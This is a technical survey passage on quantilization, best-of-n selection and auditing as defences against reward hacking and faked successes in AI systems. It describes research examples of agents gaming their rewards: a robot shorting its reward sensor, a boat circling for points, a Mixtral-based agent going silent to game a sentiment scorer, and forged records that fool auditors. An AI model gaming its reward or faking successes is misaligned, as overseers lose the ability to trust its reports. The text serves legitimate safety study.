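*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilizing to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Without further assumptions, no agent is guaranteed to do well. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but its observations can't rule out that the shower's reward is correct and the reward for baking is false.

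Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction c of the states have a corrupt reward. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. The last assumption means that, with rewards between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, for every δ. For example, at least half of the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

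Their agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify, so at most c/(1 − δ) of the qualifying states are corrupt. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's average reward is at least

δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². The best possible reward is 1, so the agent's regret (the reward it misses per step) is at most 1 − (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, both an ordinary reinforcement learner and an agent that tries to infer the true rewards from the observed ones can have a regret close to 1.

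In the notation used for samples, f is 0.1% here and q is about 3.2%, so the agent ends up in a corrupt state at most 3.2% of the time. The large g comes from the assumption that high rewards are common, which ensures that at least 3.2% of states have a true reward of about 0.97 or more.

Randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a reward-seeking agent prefers. It would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the list first protects Quicksort from anyone who supplies those inputs on purpose.

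Some kinds of randomness don't help. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because the best-looking action leads there and so do most random ones. An agent that picks at random between the two *states* chooses the good one half the time. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, because a great many policies can get their reward from the same corrupt state. For a user of a predictor, this means f has to count every route to a fake, so a single trick that appears in thousands of slightly different samples counts as a common fake.

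The researchers tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. They ran the quantilizing agent with three thresholds. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, and its last column shows what a random choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn.

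| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing agent | Random choice of high-reward tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard method, got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did better when there were more goal tiles, as the theory predicts, but its results varied widely between runs because each run settled on one tile. With a single goal tile, it did worse than random choice at every threshold. All three thresholds excluded the empty tiles and allowed the same high-reward ones, so the selection rule alone does not explain why results differed so much between thresholds.

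In most environments, an agent can't collect high rewards by staying put. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent for these environments, but its regret bound may be much weaker and they consider it unsuitable for practical use. They are more hopeful about quantilization in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that giving up about 20% of the score would let a quantilizer choose among a large range of winning policies.

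### When ordinary behaviour hides both gains and losses

The cost guarantee requires that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this condition. Carey splits the true value of an action into a score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the hidden part of their value averages at least −k. This assumes that designers may forget to mention a mistake but do not often make it when demonstrating the task.

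If the hidden part is never positive, Taylor's theorem gives

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q.

Imitating all the demonstrations guarantees their average score minus k. A quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than k × (1/q − 1). With k = 0.1 and q = 10%, the average score has to rise by more than 0.9.

The guarantee gets weaker if the hidden part can be positive. Suppose 99% of demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 99. These cancel exactly, so k is zero and the demonstrations look harmless on average. But if the harmful 1% also have the highest scores, a 1% quantilizer picks only those and loses 99 every time. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, they can cancel out losses of any size, so only pure imitation still has a guarantee. MIRI mentions a similar weakness, that quantilizers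 do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

Carey proves that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations, depending on the numbers. Methods that maximize a weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations can do worse than any of these. They may settle on a single action, and if that action is rare enough in the demonstrations, its hidden loss can be very large without affecting k.

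The bound on how often a quantilizer selects fakes still holds, because the number of fakes is never negative. But a base distribution that does little net harm doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer will do little harm.

Carey also tested quantilizing on three tasks with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive over a hill quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's usual score, but the true value subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest scores.

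Agents that learned to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved a higher true value than those agents. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer also did substantially better than simply imitating all the demonstrations, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantee covers only Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden part is never positive.

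Carey suggests that practice may differ from theory because the networks learn from a finite set of demonstrations instead of the full base distribution, and because they copy the selected demonstrations imperfectly. A small q leaves even less data to learn from, as 1% of the Hopper demonstrations is only about 38 attempts.

### A predictor as the base distribution

A user who quantilizes a predictor's samples has a base distribution that is easy to sample from but may not be safe. Jermyn examines this case in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of trustworthy actions, so the natural substitute is a generative model trained on human text and prompted with a description of a good person attempting the task. A single sample is about as capable as such a person, so it is very unlikely to lead to an AI takeover or to solve quantum chemistry.

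Selecting from many samples makes the output more capable, but also less typical of the base distribution. The best sample might be the model's prediction of what would be produced by an able biologist on the best day of their career, a biologist more capable than any now alive, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn also expected quantilizing to be uncompetitive with training bigger models for longer, and concluded that quantilizers do not make generative models much more useful for alignment.

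A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter considered the statistical trade-off fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution is already unsafe. That danger matters because the cap multiplies f. If f is a hundred times larger than the user believes, the limit on fakes is a hundred times weaker, and no adjustment to the ranking will reveal this.

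Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist, while continually updating the model so that the work it predicts for such a biologist improves. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to AI-like authors but did not find it very comforting, because a gradual path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. If the updates come from selected samples, the small steps also compound, as in repeated rounds of best-of-n.

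Taylor proposed a variant that might ease the trade-off between capability and safety. According to MIRI, it would limit the system's impact only in a restricted domain, and so its benefits might outweigh its drawbacks. Jermyn could not see how the resulting algorithm differed from an ordinary quantilizer.

A prompt adds another difficulty, because a language model with a prompt is already quantilizing, at a q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt (RyanCarey, 2021, *RyanCarey's Shortform*). Conditioning on the prompt filters all human text, and very little of it passes. If each word of a 20-word prompt had a one-in-50 chance of coming next, an outcome could become up to about 10³⁴ times likelier, so the cap would have no practical effect.

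A prompt can be safe even when the cap is useless. Like any other condition, a prompt raises the odds of a fake only if it is more likely to appear with fakes than with genuine successes. Most of a prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording, which is about equally unlikely before genuine and faked successes and so has little effect on their ratio. But the user has to estimate f for samples that follow the prompt, rather than reuse a value from ordinary text, and the quantilizer's factor of 1/q then applies to that estimate.

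### A predictor is not the people it imitates

Even with a harmless prompt, the cap limits the quantilizer relative to the predictor, not to the people whose behaviour the predictor learned. The predictor gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and training hardly penalises this. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in KL limits. Suppose that trusted people never forge a report and the predictor gives forgery a probability of 0.1%. This adds only 0.001 nats to the predictor's loss, yet a 1% quantilizer could then forge a report 10% of the time.

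Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every possible explanation of its data and favours simple ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have, and another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event and then switch to maximizing reward. Both fit the data from before the event equally well, and the second needs only a slightly longer program, so the predictor must give it some weight. If the program is 20 bits longer, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that switches to maximizing reward after such an event is then only about 14 nats away from the predictor.

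A quantilizer's cap protects against one such switch better than a KL limit does. At q = 1%, a one-in-a-million probability can rise to at most one in 10,000. The cap gives no such protection against simple, undesirable behaviour to which the predictor already assigns a moderate probability.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent said nothing only part of the time.

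Breaking the pattern of conversation at the start used much of the budget, but staying silent afterwards used little of it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent as in shorter ones. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the unmodified model better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

If an agent kept within 10 nats of its base model always shows a behaviour, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that Mixtral gives simple behaviour of this kind too high a probability, and that selection can exploit the error. A quantilizer with q at 1 in 22,000 has the same limit,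 so it could exploit the same error.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend instead keeps a set of plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a cap of 1/q relative to the imitator is also a cap of 1/q relative to people. Its probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator, though. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible.

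### Quantilizing one step at a time

The Mixtral limit applied to the whole conversation. If a user instead sets a limit for each step, the limits multiply. Suppose a sample consists of k steps and the user quantilizes each one, given the steps before it. Each step can become at most 1/q times likelier, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The sequence can therefore become up to

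(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^k

times likelier. Three steps at q = 1% allow a factor of one million, as do 20 steps at q = 50%. For a text of 300 words, choosing each word from the top 90% of the distribution allows a factor of about 5 × 10¹³. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The danger is harm that depends on a combination of steps. A lab report might have 20 independent readings, where higher readings score better and any one reading in the upper half is unremarkable. About one report in a million has all 20 readings in the upper half. A user who picks each reading from the top 50% gets such a report every time, although no single reading becomes more than twice as likely. If reports that consistent are almost always fabricated, the user will almost always get a fabricated one.

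If each step causes harm independently of the others, the total expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, doubling the expected harm of each of 20 independent steps only doubles the total. Users can rarely be sure that their steps are independent, particularly if another agent in the predicted world responds to the pattern of steps.

Ranking whole samples avoids the multiplication but lowers the average score. Suppose a report has two parts, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the report is fake whenever both parts score above 0.9, which happens in 1% of reports. Taking each part from its own top 10% gives an average total score of 1.9, and every report is fake. Taking whole reports from the top 10% by total score gives an average of about 1.7, and 10% are fake.

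Whole plans are also harder to rank than single steps when the user will act on them. A plan that succeeds in the sample may meet different events in reality, so the user has to rank policies that specify an action for each case, and many of those policies may lead to the same fake. The user can instead keep selecting step by step and divide the permitted factor among the steps. If the user splits a total factor of 100 evenly over 20 steps, each step has to come from the top 79% of the distribution, which discards only about the worst fifth of the options.

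## Setting the strength of selection from measured outcomes

The best setting for a quantilizer depends on how common genuine and faked successes are, which its user may not know. If the user can find out what really happened in some of the samples, they can use that data to choose the strength of selection. Most methods for this come from work in which a reward model scores a language model's answers. In the experiments, the measured outcome is usually either whether an answer is correct or its score from a second reward model that stands in for human judgment.

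### Finding the best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe an algorithm called HedgeTune, which estimates how large n can get before best-of-n makes true outcomes worse. It starts from a set of samples, each with a score and a measured outcome, and replaces each score with its percentile rank u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), so this one set is enough to estimate the average outcome for every n. If v(u) is the average outcome at percentile u, the best n satisfies

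∫ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The middle factor is positive for roughly the top 1/n of samples and negative for the rest. Raising n therefore helps as long as the outcomes at the very top are good enough compared with those further down.

In the running example, 1% of samples are genuine successes and 0.1% are fakes that outscore everything else. If a genuine success counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the best n is about 240, as found earlier, and the user selects a fake 21% of the time. If a fake does five times as much harm as a genuine success does good, the best n drops to about 61, and the user selects a fake 6% of the time. The measured values therefore have to include the harm that fakes do.

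The measured samples also have to contain some fakes. A random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case outcomes would seem to improve with every increase in n.

The average outcome can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one whatever the true outcomes are. Suppose the only genuine successes are the top 10% of samples by score, except for those between the 99.9th and 99.999th percentiles, which are fakes. Best-of-n then succeeds 95% of the time at n = 50, 6% at n = 5,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The claim holds if v(u) changes direction at most once, as in the running example.

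They tested the method on answers from a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Like Gao and colleagues, they took a larger reward model's scores as the "true" values and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it, in some runs after corrupting 25% of the training labels. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where the true value rose and then fell as selection got stronger. When the smaller reward model's scores conflicted with the true values throughout, it was best not to select at all.

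### Choosing less greedily

A user can also weaken selection without reducing n. Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(score / τ).

The temperature τ controls how greedy the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at very high temperatures it picks almost uniformly among the n samples.

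At a fixed temperature τ, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches a limit as the number of samples n grows. To get this limiting distribution, multiply each sample's base probability by exp(score/τ) and rescale. It has the highest average score for its KL divergence from the base. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the limit and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n, which is 0.014 nats for τ = 0.5 and n = 100.

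The temperature τ also limits how much selection can favour any sample. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every sample's weight lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), so selection can make a sample at most e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was before selection, however many samples the user draws. This limit is 7.4 at τ = 0.5 and 148 at τ = 0.2.

HedgeTune can also set the temperature. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best temperature, score and true outcome are uncorrelated among the selected samples. If higher-scoring samples still tend to have better outcomes, the temperature is too high. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and true value for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved a true value around 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

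Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise find that softening the choice helps most when the scores are poor. An earlier version of their paper measures the error in the scores by

τ × log(average of exp(error² / τ)),

where the average is over unselected samples. At high temperatures, this is close to the ordinary mean squared error. As the temperature falls, rare large errors count for more. If one sample in 1,000 is a fake with an error of 1 and all other scores are exact, the mean squared error is only 0.001, but this measure gives 0.31 at τ = 0.1. A score can thus look accurate on random samples and still be unsafe to select on.

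### Separating the number of samples from the strength of selection

In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that a good sample is available, but it also strengthens selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can make best-of-n do worse than other methods even at the best n. If ε is the root mean squared error of the scores, best-of-n's shortfall in average true value can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is of order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

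Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws n samples and gives each one the weight

max(0, score − c) / β.

The user chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples in order, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A sample's weight is approximately the factor by which selection changes its probability. For small β, that factor is at most about R/β, where R is the highest possible score.

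Suppose fakes score 1, genuine successes score 0.9 and visible failures score 0, with the same proportions as before. With enough samples, the results depend only on β.

| β | Fake | Genuine success | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Best-of-n would select only fakes as n grew. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 would stay at 10% fakes, but it too would select only fakes if the user set β far too low.

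Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β and a large enough n, the average true value never falls below a floor. They note that performance can still start above this floor and decline towards it. The best β depends on the size of the score errors and on how often the base model produces good answers, neither of which can be determined from the scores.

The researchers generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 samples. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism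 but a fixed n for best-of-n. When the researchers tuned n too, the two methods performed similarly.

### Disagreements among the later papers

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block, who also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. They judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its output beats a random sample from the base model. Raters of language models usually compare answers in pairs, so the size of an answer's true value may mean little. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the method of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse than the alternative Sriraman and Block propose.

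That alternative is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, applied to n samples. Sriraman and Block derive it as the best way to raise the average score when there is a penalty for making any output more than M times likelier. Drawing more samples then no longer strengthens selection, but the user still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people don't need this protection.

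The two papers use different measures, average value and win rate. If outcomes are only good or bad, the measures are equivalent, and both papers predict that a tuned best-of-n will do well. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why it did so well in their experiments, where every answer was right or wrong. The measures differ when some failures are much worse than others. A win rate counts a faked success that destroys a building as one loss, the same as a slightly worse essay. Average value is therefore the better measure for fakes that could do serious harm.

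Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. If very few samples score near the maximum, selection needs a greedy rule to pick them out. If many do, the paper recommends the more cautious linear weights of Huang and colleagues, because a greedy rule gains little and is more vulnerable to errors in the scores. The paper calls this second case "heavy-tailed", although the term usually refers to rare, extremely high scores.

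Their method estimates from the top √n scores how densely samples crowd towards the maximum, and uses the result to set a number α between 1 and 2. Each sample then gets the weight

[1 + (α − 1) × score/τ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the method becomes soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 the weights are linear in the score. With τ = 0.1, a sample with the top score of 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of a sample with a score of 0 under soft best-of-n, 36 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 2. On mathematics and multiple-choice problems with up to 1,024 samples, the method was more accurate than linear weights and, unlike best-of-n, did not lose accuracy as the number of samples grew large.

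The estimate uses only scores, so it cannot show whether high-scoring samples are genuine or faked. Hsu and colleagues also warn that it can go wrong when the scores form several clusters, as they may well do when genuine and faked records are mixed. The estimate is noisy below about 50 samples, and the method has its own settings that need validation.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the method of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including good ones. They lower the scores of individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score.

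On GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it was still 81.1% at n = 512. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading that accuracy fell to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. A user needs measured outcomes to discover that they should ignore the score. The penalty also works only against fakes that look unfamiliar, so a forger who copies ordinary successes would avoid it.

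### What audits cost

An audit means finding out a sample's true outcome. If a fraction f of samples are fakes, the probability of finding none in m audits of randomly chosen samples is (1 − f)^m. This falls to 5% at about m = 3/f, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one sample in 1,000 is a fake, a user therefore needs to audit about 3,000 samples and find no fakes.

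Selection increases the number of audits needed if the user audits unselected samples. In the worst case, best-of-100 makes fakes 100 times as common, so keeping them below 5% of selected samples requires f to be below 0.05%. Showing this takes about 6,000 clean audits. The user could instead run best-of-100 repeatedly and audit only the winners. Then 60 clean audits are enough, because if 5% or more of the winners were fakes, 60 audits in a row would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

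| Selection | Fakes to stay below | Clean audits of unselected samples | Clean audits of selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 5% | 600 | 60 |
| Best-of-100 | 5% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 30,000 | 300 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 300 |

Both approaches to best-of-100 at 5% require drawing about 6,000 samples, but the second requires auditing only about 60 of them. Its result holds only for the score and the n that the user tested. Auditing all 6,000 unselected samples would cover any score, and would also show that best-of-10 selects a fake at most 0.5% of the time. Either set of audits goes out of date if the user changes the predictor or sets a more demanding condition, since both can change f.

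These figures assume that no audit finds a fake. If one does, the user needs about 95 audits instead of 60 to support the same claim. Even a good system will often fail a test that requires 60 audits with no fakes. If 1% of selected samples are fakes, 60 audits find at least one 45% of the time.

Audit results that a user relied on to choose a setting are weak evidence that the setting is safe. Suppose a user tries ten settings, each of which selects fakes 5% of the time, and audits 60 samples from each. There is a 38% chance that at least one audit finds no fakes, and the user would naturally choose that setting. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it applies equally to an n chosen by HedgeTune. To avoid it, the user has to audit a fresh set of samples after choosing.

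### Forecasting events too rare to observe

A set of audits that finds no fakes gives only an upper limit on their rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare events that a small test has not yet produced. For each of a few hundred prompts, they measure the probability p that a model gives some unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be measurable even when it is tiny. They take the ten prompts with the highest values of p, fit a straight line to −log(−log p) against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

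Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of about one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The method would then predict a p of about one in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten prompts happen to rank highest. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption an adversary could easily violate.

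A user could apply this to a known kind of fake, such as a particular line of code that overwrites a test result. The user can compute p for a specific text from the model's word probabilities, without sampling. For less specific outputs, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords. If only an audit can reveal the fake, the same approach would take at least a million audits.

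### Audits that the fake also deceives

Every method in this section requires measuring true outcomes for at least a small set of samples. Khalaf and colleagues call this a main limitation of HedgeTune, and suggest getting the true values from a language-model judge or a compute-intensive reward model. This helps if the judge or reward model catches what the selection score misses, but not if the same faked record misleads both.

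Suppose the auditor in the running example counts every fake as a genuine success. The measured success rate of best-of-n is then 1 − 0.989^n, which rises with n, so HedgeTune would return the largest n available. At n = 10,000, every selected sample would pass the audit, and nearly all of them would be fakes.

An audit that misses some fakes can still put a limit on the fake rate. If the auditor detects a fraction d of fakes and finds none in m audited samples, the user can be 95% confident that the fake rate is below about 3/(m × d). With sixty clean audits, the limit is 5% if the auditor catches every fake, 10% if half and 50% if one in ten. The user needs an estimate of d, and can get one by planting known fakes among the audited samples. This gives little evidence of how well the auditor would detect kinds of fakes nobody has thought of.

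Auditors therefore need access to more than the record. For example, they could enter the vault to examine the diamond, or test a program on a machine that the program cannot alter.

Some samples have no outcome that anyone could inspect. If a predictor writes a research report about experiments in an imagined future, the user can't check the experiments themselves, only claims that would also hold in the real world. Plans of action do have outcomes, but learning the true outcome usually means carrying out the plan. If 5% of the selected plans lead to fakes, auditing 60 would mean carrying out about three that do. That is acceptable when a fake means a dropped milk carton, but not when a single one could be catastrophic.
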